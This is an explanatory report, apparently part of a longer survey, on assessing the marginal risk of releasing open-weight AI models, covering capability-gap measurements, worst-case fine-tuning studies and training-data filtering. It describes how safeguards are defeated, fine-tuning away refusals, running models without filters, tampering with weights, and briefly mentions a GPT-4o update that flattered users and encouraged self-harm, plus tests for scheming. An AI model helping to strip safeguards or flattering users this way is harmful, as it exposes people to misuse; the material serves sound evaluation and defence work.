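| Personalised scam emails | Full | Partial | None | None | Partial | None |
| Malware | Partial | None | Partial | None | Partial | None |
| Disinformation | Full | Partial | None | None | Partial | Full |
| Biological weapons | Full | None | Partial | None | None | None |
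| Voice-cloning scams | Full | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Full |
| Intimate images without consent | Full | Partial | None | Partial | Partial | None |
| Child sexual abuse images | Full | Full | Full | Full | Full | Full |

*How fully each study addressed each step.*

The only complete analysis was a 2023 study by Thiel, Stroebel and Portnoff of computer-generated child sexual abuse images. They established the baseline, finding that less than 1 percent of the abuse material on the forums they examined was photorealistic and computer-generated. They also showed that most of the computer-generated material came from Stable Diffusion, an open image model, and examined the weaknesses of several possible defences.

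The other studies mostly left out the comparison with existing risk. The biological weapons study did not examine what an attacker could learn from the internet. The disinformation study calculated how much a model reduces the cost of writing propaganda but left out the cost of distributing it, which Kapoor and colleagues think is probably much larger.

A low grade means that a study does not establish a marginal risk, and the real risk could still be large. Some of the studies were not designed to compare open models with anything. Several of the 25 people who wrote the framework also worked for organisations that publish or host open models, including Meta, EleutherAI and Hugging Face, but the group gives a reason for each grade, so readers can check its judgement. In November 2026, Tse and colleagues described the same problem the group had identified, writing that most evaluations still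 fail to compare models systematically with a baseline.

### How far open-weight models trail closed ones

Government institutes and independent researchers now regularly measure part of the baseline. They test an open-weight model, find the earliest closed model that did about as well, and count the months between the two releases. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) treats this gap as preparation time, during which defenders can use the best closed models to find and repair weaknesses before attackers get similar capabilities without safeguards.

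In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the frontier in cyber capabilities, down from six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. AISI tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro in two ways.

The first was a set of 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a website or breaking weak encryption. Eighteen were suited to a technical person with little security knowledge, 25 to someone with one to three years' experience, 19 to someone with three to ten years' experience, and eight to an expert. Each model had five attempts at every task. GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months before it, and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched one released five months before it.

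AISI also used cyber ranges, simulated computer networks in which a model must carry out a whole attack by itself. One range, "The Last Ones", imitates a company network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which came out almost seven months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the best closed models for cyber tasks.

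The open-weight models were cheaper. At advertised prices, a full run on the range cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Price matters for marginal risk because an attacker with a fixed budget can make more attempts with a cheaper model. AISI's actual costs may have differed because it did not run the open-weight models through their developers' own services.

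The ranges are easier to attack than a well-defended company network because they have no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI also considers the ranges weaker evidence than its short tasks because it has fewer of them. On the other hand, it made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open-weight models, so it probably underestimated their abilities slightly.

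The American counterpart of AISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), reached a similar result. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model matched Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older, in cyber capabilities, and GPT-5.2, which was six months older, in overall capabilities. CAISI ran the downloaded weights on its own servers. It tested the American models with the safeguards around them turned off, so the comparison measured what the models could do, not what an ordinary customer could get from them.

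The gap between GLM-5.2 and Mythos Preview depended heavily on the test. On difficult science questions, GLM-5.2 scored 91 percent and Mythos Preview 93 percent. On ExploitBench, which measures how far a model can get in turning 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into attacks, GLM-5.2 scored 21 percent and Mythos Preview 57 percent. An average over many subjects can therefore hide a large gap in the subject relevant to a particular threat.

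CAISI also found that GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests but never refused during ten exploit-building tasks that did not state a harmful purpose. CAISI used only prompts in these tests and did not test copies of the model with the refusals removed.

*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports joint tests that the two institutes ran shortly before Moonshot AI published the model's weights. The result depends on whether the baseline is closed or open-weight models. Kimi K3 completed 17 steps of "The Last Ones" on average, while the best American models, which are closed, completed 28.5. In ExploitBench, Kimi K3 never gained the ability to run arbitrary code on the target, while those models did so for 20 of the 41 flaws on average. But it completed more steps of "The Last Ones" than GLM-5.2, previously the strongest open-weight model,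 which averaged 11.

Kimi K3 also finished the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. The institutes concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if someone gave it initial access. They called the assessment preliminary, partly because they based their estimate of the model's overall cyber ability on ExploitBench alone.

In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compared the stronger Kimi K3.1 Pro with a closed model from June on three new ranges with stronger security measures. It found that the gap was roughly unchanged.

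Other researchers have measured the gap with different tests. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses an index of cyber tests from Epoch AI, the research group behind the Firefox experiment. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives the group's estimates for general capability. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) uses another general index and measures how long before the release of a model's weights a public closed model first reached the same score.

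| Measured by | Subject | Open-weight models | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, 2025 | Cyber | Releases from January to September 2025 | 6–10 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cyber | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4–7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Cyber | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General | Average of leading models | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | Average of leading models | 4 months |
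| CAISI, July 2026 | General | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days at release |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | Amazon Ergo | 175 days at release |

These figures differ partly because a model's gap is shorter at release than it is later. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. By 3 December, 29 days later, it was still the best open-weight model on Raschka's index, but it was 93 days behind. Amazon Ergo, the leading American open-weight model, had been out for only two days and was 177 days behind.

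The measured gap also depends on the choice of tests. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on tests whose questions are public, but eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can train for public tests, deliberately or by accident, so these tests may understate the gap.

Raschka counted only closed models that the public could use, and pointed out that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased ones. Excluding unreleased models is reasonable for measuring marginal risk, since attackers can't use them. It makes less sense for estimating how long defenders have to prepare, because a developer can give them access to a model before its release.

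### The assessment of Inkling

The American company Thinking Machines made marginal risk the main test for its first open-weight language models, Inkling and Inkling-Small, in July 2026. Its *A Safe Path to Open Weights* explains that neither model was among the most capable available, so the company asked whether publishing them would add material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models.

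Its own staff tested the models' knowledge of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and of cyberattacks, and their ability to apply it. They also tried a broad range of harmful requests, including tasks in which the models could use software tools. Another set of tests paired harmful requests with harmless ones that looked similar, in 17 languages and in text, images and sound. The results were similar to those of other open-weight models.

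Four outside organisations got early access to the Inkling models. Scale AI looked for general misuse, and Handshake AI tested conversations about suicide, eating disorders and child safety. FAR.AI tried to draw out dangerous capabilities in weapons and cyberattacks, while Apollo Research looked for scheming and sabotage by the models themselves. None reported a capability that would meaningfully increase real-world risk beyond what existing open-weight models allowed. Where safeguards were the issue, none found Inkling's meaningfully weaker than those of existing open-weight models.

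In the third kind of testing, worst-case fine-tuning, the company trained copies of the models to comply with harmful requests. These copies still performed about as well as existing open-weight models on weapons and cyber tasks.

Thinking Machines concluded that the release was unlikely to add material risk, because attackers could already download models that were as strong or stronger in the dangerous subjects, and defenders already had to deal with them. The company also considered whether Inkling's handling of images and sound, or the ease of customising it, might make harmful capabilities easier to use, and decided that neither model meaningfully broadened access to them.

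The argument is sound if the tests were good and the comparison models were well chosen. Readers can't check this from the company's account, which includes no scores, names of comparison models, or numerical threshold for "material". The baseline was also lenient, because testing against existing open-weight models can show that Inkling is no worse than they are, but not that releasing them was acceptable.

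A lighter assessment may still be reasonable for a model of this kind. Tse and colleagues recommend basing the level of assessment on how a model compares with the best closed models. They say a model that exceeds them should get the most intensive testing and an outside audit, while a simplified evaluation can be enough for one well below them. Thinking Machines expects to need a different approach as its models get closer to the frontier. It has not yet decided what evidence would justify wider access, or what change in capability should stop a release.

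### When small additions compound

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) argue in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that small increases in risk from successive releases can compound into a substantial increase in total risk, even if each release looks acceptable by itself.

Some invented numbers show how. Suppose that the risk of a major cyberattack on a country's hospitals is 2 percent a year, and that each new open-weight release raises it by a tenth of its current level. After n releases, the yearly risk is:

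2% × 1.1ⁿ

The first release raises the yearly risk from 2 to 2.2 percent. The tenth raises it from about 4.7 to 5.2 percent. If every developer accepts an addition of less than half a percentage point, all ten releases pass, but together they raise the risk to about 2.6 times its original level.

The example assumes that every release adds to the risk, but some may not. An attacker who already has one good model gains little from another that is equally good, so most of the increase should come from releases that are stronger, cheaper or easier to use than anything before them. A developer that never exceeded the existing baseline would add almost nothing. But a rule of "no material increase" still allows small increases, and a single developer that ignores the rule raises the baseline for everyone else.

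One response is to measure every release against the risk on a fixed date. If the ten developers agreed to keep the yearly risk within one percentage point of its original 2 percent, the first four releases would pass, raising it to 2.9 percent. This stops the drift, but the fifth developer would have to hold back a model that adds only 0.3 points, after the first four had together added 0.9. Developers might then hurry to release first. The baseline would also become outdated, because closed models and ordinary hacking tools change the risk even when nobody releases weights.

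Developers could also set an absolute limit. Tse and colleagues propose suspending a release whenever the model crosses a "red line" in a subject such as biological threats or cyberattacks. The limit would apply even if a competitor had already released a model that crosses it, though suspending the release might be less useful if attackers could download the competitor's model instead.

Better defences can offset the increase. In the example, defenders would have to cut the risk by about 9 percent after each release to keep it at 2 percent. Thinking Machines says its approach works only if defences improve as quickly as models do, but it hasn't settled how to measure whether they are improving fast enough.

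Tse and colleagues also recommend that developers periodically review whether the cumulative trend in capabilities has changed the level of risk at which they should release a model. They do not say how often, and one developer has no control over what the others publish. A public institute that tests many companies' models on the same tasks is better placed to do this review. It would have to track the capability available to attackers as well as the gap, because AISI found in December that the gap had broadly held but openly available models had become more capable at cyberattacks.

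## Testing what a modified model could do

In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI tested the company's open-weight model, gpt-oss, on written questions about making biological threats. It scored about zero because it refused to answer. They then trained a copy to stop refusing and to do better at biology, and the copy scored above 20 percent, their rough estimate for human experts. The first test had mostly measured the model's willingness to answer, which anyone with the weights can change.

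For this reason, some developers of open-weight models attack their own models before release. In worst-case fine-tuning, which OpenAI calls "malicious fine-tuning", a developer trains a copy of its model for harmful tasks and tests the copy. Thinking Machines did this with Inkling, but OpenAI has published a much more detailed account.

### Why ordinary tests give a lower bound

Most safety tests search for prompts that make a model do something harmful. The worst behaviour the testers find shows only that the true worst case is at least that bad, as Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) explain in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*. Nobody can try every prompt, since there are more possible strings of 20 tokens than particles in the known universe. Someone who has the weights can also change the model itself:

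worst result found by testers ≤ worst result from any prompt ≤ worst result from any prompt and any modification

Che and colleagues propose adding tests in which evaluators tamper with a model by changing its weights or the intermediate numbers it computes while running. They compare this to designing a building to hold several times the load it should ever have to carry.

In the main experiment, the researchers started with one small model, Meta's Llama 3 with eight billion parameters. They used eight methods to suppress its knowledge of biology that could help someone make a weapon, and saved 65 versions. They then attacked every version in 11 ways, five using prompts and six using tampering, and used a multiple-choice exam to measure how much of the knowledge came back.

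The original model got 70 percent of the questions right. For seven of the eight methods, the best version got between 24 and 32 percent, about the same as guessing among four answers. The most successful prompts raised these scores to 39 percent at most, so a tester who used only prompts might have concluded that the knowledge was mostly gone. Tampering raised them to between 57 and 71 percent. For the eighth method, the score after tampering was lower, at 36 percent, but the method had also left the model less able to write fluently.

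Che and colleagues also tested whether tampering could predict the success of prompts not yet invented. On 64 of the 65 versions, the better of two kinds of fine-tuning recovered at least as much knowledge as the best prompt attack. As a harder test, researchers at AISI ran a prompt attack that they kept secret from most of the team, and fine-tuning did at least as well on 60 versions. A developer can therefore use fine-tuning to make a cautious estimate of what future prompts might extract, even from a closed model.

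Predicting the exact result is harder. When the researchers added tampering results to a statistical model that already used prompt attacks, the correlation between predicted and actual worst cases rose modestly, from 0.77 to 0.83. All 65 versions also came from the same small model. In a second experiment, on nine models trained to refuse harmful requests, fine-tuning again tended to work better than prompts, but the sample was too small to show whether one result reliably predicted the other.

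Tse and colleagues describe tampering tests as giving "tighter upper bounds" on what an attacker could extract. That is roughly right for an attacker who uses only prompts, but one who can also modify the weights may tamper with the model more effectively than the testers did, so for that attacker the test gives only a lower bound.

### The safety gap

Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, measured how much a model's safeguards hold back. The researchers, from the nonprofit FAR.AI, multiplied two scores:

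effective dangerous capability = accuracy on a knowledge exam × share of harmful requests the model answers

The safety gap is a model's effective dangerous capability without its safeguards minus its effective dangerous capability with them. A model that contains extensive knowledge but refuses every request scores zero on this measure of capability until someone removes the refusals.

The researchers tested Llama 3 models ranging from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. Accuracy on the biology exam rose with model size, from about 55 percent to about 85 percent, and removing the safeguards barely changed it. Removing them did increase the share of harmful requests the models answered, from less than 5 percent for most of the original models to as much as 95 percent for the modified copies.

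Suppose the smallest and largest models both went from answering 5 percent of harmful requests to answering 95 percent. The gap would be about 0.50 for the smallest model and 0.77 for the largest. These figures understate the difference between the two models because random guessing earns 25 percent on the exam. The smallest model scores 30 points above that level, and the largest scores 60 points above it.

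With safeguards in place, effective dangerous capability stayed roughly constant as the models grew, apart from one Llama model that refused less often. Someone who tested only the released versions would have found the largest model about as harmless as the smallest. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 models, from half a billion to 72 billion parameters, showed the same pattern. Tse and colleagues therefore advise developers to estimate the gap before deciding how large a model to train.

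Two families of models from 2024 can't establish a general law, and neither had safeguards designed to resist tampering. The formula also combines answers to harmless exam questions with compliance on dangerous ones. If models are worse at answering dangerous questions than harmless ones, as Dombrowski and colleagues concede they may be, the formula overstates the danger.

### OpenAI's study of gpt-oss

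Wallace and colleagues studied gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the two gpt-oss models that OpenAI released in August 2025. They focused on biology and cybersecurity, two of the three risks that OpenAI tracks under its safety policy. They left out the third, AI that improves itself, because they thought the model was far from dangerous in that area and a little extra training wouldn't change that.

They used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks, a program scores the attempts, and training makes higher-scoring behaviour more likely. They trained one copy only to stop refusing. Its refusal rate fell to nearly zero with little loss of ability, which shows that the refusals would do little to hinder a capable attacker. Another copy also practised biology tasks with a web browser. A third practised 264 "capture the flag" challenges, puzzles in which the player breaks into a system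 to find hidden text.

The researchers compared these copies with three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and with OpenAI's closed model o3. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below "High" capability, the level at which a model could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. In the biology tests, the researchers used a version of o3 that didn't refuse requests, to simulate an attack that had got past its safeguards.

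| Biology test | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against o3 | Against open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Practical knowledge that is rarely written down | One point higher | About equal to Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in published lab protocols | Lower | Slightly above DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Written answers about making biological threats | Lower | No clear difference from any of the three |
| Finding errors in unpublished lab protocols | Lower | Clearly higher than all three |
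| Four tests run with SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit | About equal on average | 3–5 points above DeepSeek R1-0528 with a browser |

The fine-tuned model still did worse than human experts at finding errors in protocols, even though the researchers had trained it specifically for this. The unmodified gpt-oss also beat the other open-weight models on the unpublished protocols, so anyone who downloaded it could get part of the fine-tuned model's lead without fine-tuning it.

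Fine-tuning improved performance much less in cybersecurity than in biology. Scores on professional-level challenges rose slightly, but the increase could have been due to chance, and they stayed below o3's. In five simulated computer networks, every model failed every time unless the researchers gave it hints. Most of the improvement in biology had come from removing refusals and adding the browser, but gpt-oss had never refused the cyber tasks and rarely found anything useful online. It mostly failed for reasons not specific to cybersecurity, such as managing its time badly or giving up too early on a promising approach.

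The researchers fine-tuned gpt-oss but not the other open-weight models in the comparison. An attacker could presumably have improved those too, so the study probably overstates what gpt-oss added.

In its model card for gpt-oss, OpenAI reports that its internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the fine-tuned model did not reach High capability in either subject. OpenAI released the weights, a decision to which Wallace and colleagues say their findings contributed. They say the release might add a small amount of biological capability to what was already available, but warn against relying only on comparisons with what already exists, because small additions can compound.

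OpenAI also asked outsiders to review the method, including the nonprofit evaluator METR, which made 17 recommendations and marked six as urgent. OpenAI said it had adopted nine, while METR (2025) counted eight adopted and one partly addressed. Among other changes prompted by the reviewers, OpenAI reran all the models on a corrected version of the published-protocol test after METR asked for extra checks on it.

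OpenAI only partly addressed the recommendation to publish clear criteria for High capability. It told METR that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology but shared neither the thresholds nor the reasoning behind them. This makes the central conclusion hard to check. METR points out that o3 had already beaten the expert baseline on three of four biology tests, so the conclusion depended heavily on the fourth, and readers can't tell what score would have stopped the release.

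METR's task was also narrow. METR could recommend only changes OpenAI could make within 14 working days, and OpenAI did not ask it whether releasing the weights was a good idea. It worked under a nondisclosure agreement and had to remove a reference to an earlier draft of the study, though it says it changed none of its conclusions.

Newer models have overtaken all the models in the comparison. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) notes that by December 2025 DeepSeek had an open-weight model that outscored OpenAI's newer GPT-5 on many reasoning tests. Kimi K2's successors now include the far stronger Kimi K3.1 Pro. In cybersecurity, o3 and gpt-oss had failed on every simulated network without hints. Kimi K3 has completed a whole attack on a different simulated network, and GLM-5.3 built working exploits in Epoch AI's Firefox experiment.

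A new model that stayed below o3 after worst-case fine-tuning would now be far behind the frontier. Cyber training hardly helped gpt-oss, largely because the model was bad at long tasks in general. Its successors are much better at long tasks, so cyber training may help them more.

### Choosing an attacker to imitate

To fine-tune a model as an attacker would, a developer has to decide what kind of attacker to imitate. Zhang's taxonomy, written at Tsinghua University, classifies attackers by six attributes, each with four or five tiers. The tiers draw on research into terrorism, biological weapons and computer security.

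| Attribute | Lowest tier | Highest tier | Attacker in the gpt-oss study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical sophistication | Writes prompts in existing apps | Makes breakthroughs in AI | Can retrain a model |
| Prior domain knowledge | None that is relevant | Intuitive mastery | Can collect specialist data |
| Organisational capacity | One person or a few | An institution of 100 or more people | Not stated |
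| Operational infrastructure | Publicly available resources | Large permanent facilities | Strong training infrastructure |
| Financial capacity | Under $1,000 | $10 million or more | Computing budget in the millions of dollars |
| Time horizon | Under 24 hours | Over six months | Not stated |

*The last column applies Zhang's attributes to the description by Wallace and colleagues.*

Keeping the attributes separate helps describe attackers who don't fit on a scale from weak to strong. For example, a small group of extremists might have little money and no laboratory, but plenty of time and a member who knows the subject well.

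The profile affects the result through test settings such as how many attempts the model gets. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts at each professional hacking challenge to solve 75 percent of them. Someone searching a downloaded program for flaws could make that many attempts, but someone attacking a live network probably couldn't, because the failures would expose them. Developers who assume different numbers of attempts can therefore report very different risks for equally capable models.

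Zhang surveyed the safety policies of 12 developers and found that few describe an attacker precisely. Magic specifies a talented computer science undergraduate with three months and $1 million of computing. Microsoft uses phrases such as "low-skilled actor", and Cohere, NAVER and Nvidia describe no attacker. Most of the detailed descriptions come from developers of closed models. DeepSeek and MiniMax, whose open-weight models are the most exposed to modification, have published little on the subject.

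A single attacker profile may not be enough for testing an open-weight model. The attacker in the gpt-oss study needed skills that a novice lacks, but OpenAI's definition of High capability in biology is about help for novices. Both profiles apply if a skilled team publishes a copy of the model with its safeguards removed and novices then use it. To test for that case, a developer would have to assume that a skilled team modifies the model and a novice uses it.

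Defining the relevant people in advance is also useful in uplift studies. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), by researchers at Amazon, has evaluators set out beforehand who counts as a non-expert, which attack scenarios to cover and what result would cross the threshold. It also separates early warning signs from confirmed findings, so a worrying result in a quick test leads to a proper study instead of being treated as conclusive.

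### How much testing a model deserves

Testing every model as thoroughly as gpt-oss would be wasteful, and many developers couldn't afford it. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (2026), which reports on workshops held by the European Commission's AI Office, judges a test partly by how much it reveals about the risk in question. An informative test must account for how people will access the model. By that standard, a test of refusals reveals little about the risk from a skilled attacker once the weights are public.

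*Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) argues that existing practices were largely designed for closed models, and proposes evaluation approaches suited to open ones. It reviews 37 families of open-weight models released between January 2025 and April 2026. Only one family met the approaches numbered PE1 to PE4, and most met none of them.

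Tse and colleagues consider worst-case fine-tuning a necessary step before an open-weight release, although they accept simpler evaluations for models well below the frontier. These positions are compatible if the developer of a weak model can run a cheap version of the test. The developer could remove the refusals from one copy and check whether it performs better on dangerous tasks than older models whose refusals have also been removed. If it doesn't, spending millions of dollars on further training would probably be hard to justify.

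A developer also has to decide when an old test result no longer applies. Tse and colleagues recommend retesting the affected parts when a developer uses new training data or methods, changes the architecture, adds the ability to use tools or act as an agent, or releases the model in a different form. For example, a company that tested a model for its own API would need to test it again before publishing the weights.

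*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) points out that a developer tests one version of a model, and modified copies may fail tests that the original passed. No mechanism ensures that anyone tests these copies before use. A hosting platform could test them, but *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) warns that tampering tests are expensive to run on thousands of models because each test requires further training. Shared tools may reduce the work. According to the University of Waterloo's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models*, researchers there and at three other universities have built a common set of tampering tests called TamperBench, which they hope others will improve.

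### What worst-case tests can miss

An attacker may spend more on modifying a model than the developer did in its tests. In its study, OpenAI assumed an attacker who had millions of dollars but couldn't train a comparable model from scratch, which excludes the richest governments and companies. The study also didn't cover METR's example of a non-malicious actor, a biology start-up that could retrain the model extensively for its own research and then publish the improved weights.

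Independent evaluators have even less to spend. Dombrowski and colleagues had eight H100 chips, which weren't enough to strip the safeguards from the largest Llama model with their toolkit, so they had to write separate software for a compressed copy. Kimi K3.1 Pro has about seven times as many parameters as that Llama model. But OpenAI used the training system it uses for its own reasoning models, and few attackers have anything as good. Comparing budgets alone therefore can't reliably predict whether evaluators or attackers would get more capability out of a model.

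Attackers have a clearer advantage over time, because people can connect a released model to better software, train it on new data or apply methods that nobody knew when the developer ran its tests. Wallace and colleagues gave gpt-oss only basic tools and acknowledge that more elaborate ones, such as software that divides a task among several copies of a model, might have improved its scores. They also didn't try restoring the hazardous material that OpenAI had filtered out of the training data. A developer can't withdraw a released model, though it can repeat its tests years later and warn defenders about the results.

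Tse and colleagues argue that developers should leave a margin for error by treating an open-weight model as dangerous at a lower level of measured capability than a closed one. They leave the size of the margin to an overall judgement that also depends on who might use the model and how well society could cope, so two careful developers could still disagree.

Even a perfect attempt to raise a model's test scores would not establish how much harm the model could do. Most of the tests in the gpt-oss study were harmless substitutes for steps in a real attack. A model might find errors in a written protocol but be little help to someone whose cells keep dying in the laboratory. A model might also do more damage than one would expect from its scores because it is unusually easy to run or seldom makes things up. Wallace and colleagues list both among the factors missing from their estimate of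 marginal risk.

Studies with people can get closer to the answer. Zhang describes a March 2026 trial by Scale AI, SecureBio, the University of Oxford and the University of California, Berkeley, in which novices worked on biosecurity tasks. Those with access to several leading models, including o3, were about four times as accurate as those with only internet search. OpenAI had used o3 as an example of a model below the High threshold, so the trial makes "no better than o3" a less reassuring result than it seemed in August 2025. It doesn't prove that OpenAI was wrong about o3, because the novices also had other models and the tasks tested knowledge rather than laboratory work.

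## Safeguards that remain in downloaded weights

If worst-case testing shows that a modified model could be dangerous, its developer can keep the weights private or try to build in protection that survives modification. The second option is difficult because most of the protection around a closed model isn't in the weights.

### What a download leaves behind

*Media Monitor* (2026), summarizing an MIT Technology Review article, reports that Anthropic automatically screens requests to its closed models for signs of hacking or biological weapons work and can shut down accounts. Neither measure affects a downloaded copy. A developer can publish its filters as separate programs alongside the weights, but anyone who runs the model can leave them out.

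Developers of closed models can also withdraw a faulty version. In April 2025, outside testers found that an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, so OpenAI restored the previous version. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, because it cannot recall copies that people have downloaded. There were more than three million downloads a month when *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* compared the two models.

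Only what training has put into the weights, or kept out of them, travels with a download.

| Safeguard | Where it works | How someone with the weights can defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring and account bans | The developer's servers | No effort needed |
| Input and output filters | Separate programs | Run the model without them |
| Refusal training | The weights | Fine-tune briefly |
| Unlearning and tamper-resistant training | The weights | Fine-tune for longer, or with better settings |
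| Filtered training data | The weights, which lack the knowledge | Train on the missing material or put it in the prompt |

Refusal training is the weakest of the safeguards in the weights. Thinking Machines cites research showing that this training mostly affects the first few tokens of an answer. People have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models to disable their safeguards.

### Screening the training data

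Another approach is to filter subjects out of the training data. If a model never reads about a subject, fine-tuning has no hidden knowledge to bring back, and an attacker has to teach the model from the beginning. By mid-2025, several large developers had said they filtered their data, but they had given few details. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) describes its whole procedure. The researchers, from EleutherAI, AISI and the University of Oxford, tried to keep models ignorant of biology that could help someone make a weapon. As a stand-in for dangerous knowledge, they used the subjects of a public exam called WMDP-Bio, which includes questions on virus mutations and laboratory techniques.

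First, they had a language model list the key terms in 24,453 documents on these subjects. A simple program then searched all the training data for those terms. Documents with fewer than two of them went straight into the training set. This step cleared about 92 percent of the documents and took very little compute.

A small text classifier could then check the rest. The researchers had trained it on almost 200,000 examples, including biology papers labelled by experts. It estimated the probability that a document contained the unwanted material, and the researchers removed documents that scored above a threshold. An article on food hygiene, for instance, might mention pathogens and another listed term but should score below the threshold. The filtering took a day and a half on 80 H100 chips, and the classifier used less than 1 percent as much computation as training a model.

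The researchers then trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens. They trained one on the unfiltered data. The strictest filter skipped the classifier and dropped every document the word search had flagged, which removed 8.4 percent of the documents in the main phase of training and 9.4 percent in a shorter final phase. A milder version used the classifier in the final phase and removed only 5 percent of the documents there. Both versions removed plenty of harmless text, because the researchers preferred that to missing something dangerous.

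Developers have to filter training data before the most expensive part of development. If a developer learns at the end of a long training run that the filter missed too much, it may have to retrain the model from scratch.

### Testing what the models failed to learn

It is hard to show that a model doesn't know something, because it can answer multiple-choice questions correctly without knowing the subject. Random guessing on WMDP-Bio should earn 25 percent, but O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer earned 46 percent. They therefore removed the questions that three other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868. They also used a second format that measured the probability the model assigned to each answer separately, so the model never saw the four options together.

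The filtered models did no better than chance in the second format. On the multiple-choice questions, they scored lower than the unfiltered model but higher than models treated with "circuit breaking", a technique that scrambles a trained model's internal processing of chosen subjects.

The filtered models showed no loss of ordinary ability in tests of common sense, reading comprehension and 53 subjects outside the filtered area. However, the models were weak for their size even without filtering, and standard tests could miss some effects of removing a twelfth of the training documents.

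The more important test was whether an attacker could put the knowledge back. Researchers usually measure tamper resistance in fine-tuning steps, where one step is a single adjustment of the weights after the model has processed a batch of text. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) defines it formally. In simplified notation:

τ = the smallest t for which L(t) ≤ ε

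L(t) is the model's expected error on the attacker's training data after t steps, and ε is the error at which the attack counts as a success. If the error never falls that far, τ is infinite. τ depends on which weights the attacker trains, how large each adjustment is, and other settings, so the same model can have a high τ for one attack and a low τ for another.

O'Brien and colleagues attacked their models by fine-tuning them on 305 million tokens of the kind of text they had filtered out. The filtered models substantially resisted these attacks throughout, for up to 10,000 steps. The best methods applied after training resisted them for less than a tenth as long. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text did not raise the filtered models' scores, but it quickly undid circuit breaking.

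Even so, the attack took only 17 hours on two H200 chips. The researchers acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not very many, since someone able to run 100 can run thousands more for little extra money. They think good training data may be the main obstacle. Creating the WMDP exams and their documents cost more than $200,000, and truly dangerous material would presumably be harder to assemble. But nobody yet knows how much of it an attacker would need, or how good it would have to be.

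It is also unclear why the filtered models resisted tampering. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* reproduced similar resistance with few resources in the unfiltered model, which still had the knowledge, so missing knowledge may not be the explanation. If the resistance came from something else that slows fine-tuning, an attacker who changed the fine-tuning settings might get past it much sooner.

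Other evidence is more favourable to filtering. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) studied models that process protein sequences. The researchers left viral proteins out of the training data, trained models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters, and then measured how hard it was to restore the lost ability. Larger models tended to lose more from filtering in all three evaluations. This is encouraging because one might expect a larger model to fill the gaps better. But the largest of these models is about a thousandth the size of Kimi K3.1 Pro, and a model trained on much of the internet has many more ways to work out a missing fact than one trained only on proteins.

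### Knowledge supplied in the prompt

A filtered model can still use facts that the user supplies in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, then asked each question with and without the abstract. The filtered models answered well when the prompt included the abstract.

Circuit breaking helped here because it also prevented the models from using the abstract. The researchers therefore recommend combining the two methods. But none of the defences worked when they both fine-tuned the models and supplied the abstract.

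This matters most for models that can search the web. O'Brien and colleagues point out that if a search tool can find the dangerous information, a person can find it too, so the model may add little. That is less reassuring when the information is spread over many papers and it is hard to know what to look for. Human experts search their own subjects better than novices do, and the same may be true of models. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* reported that no known experiment had compared large models with and without such expertise on this kind of search.

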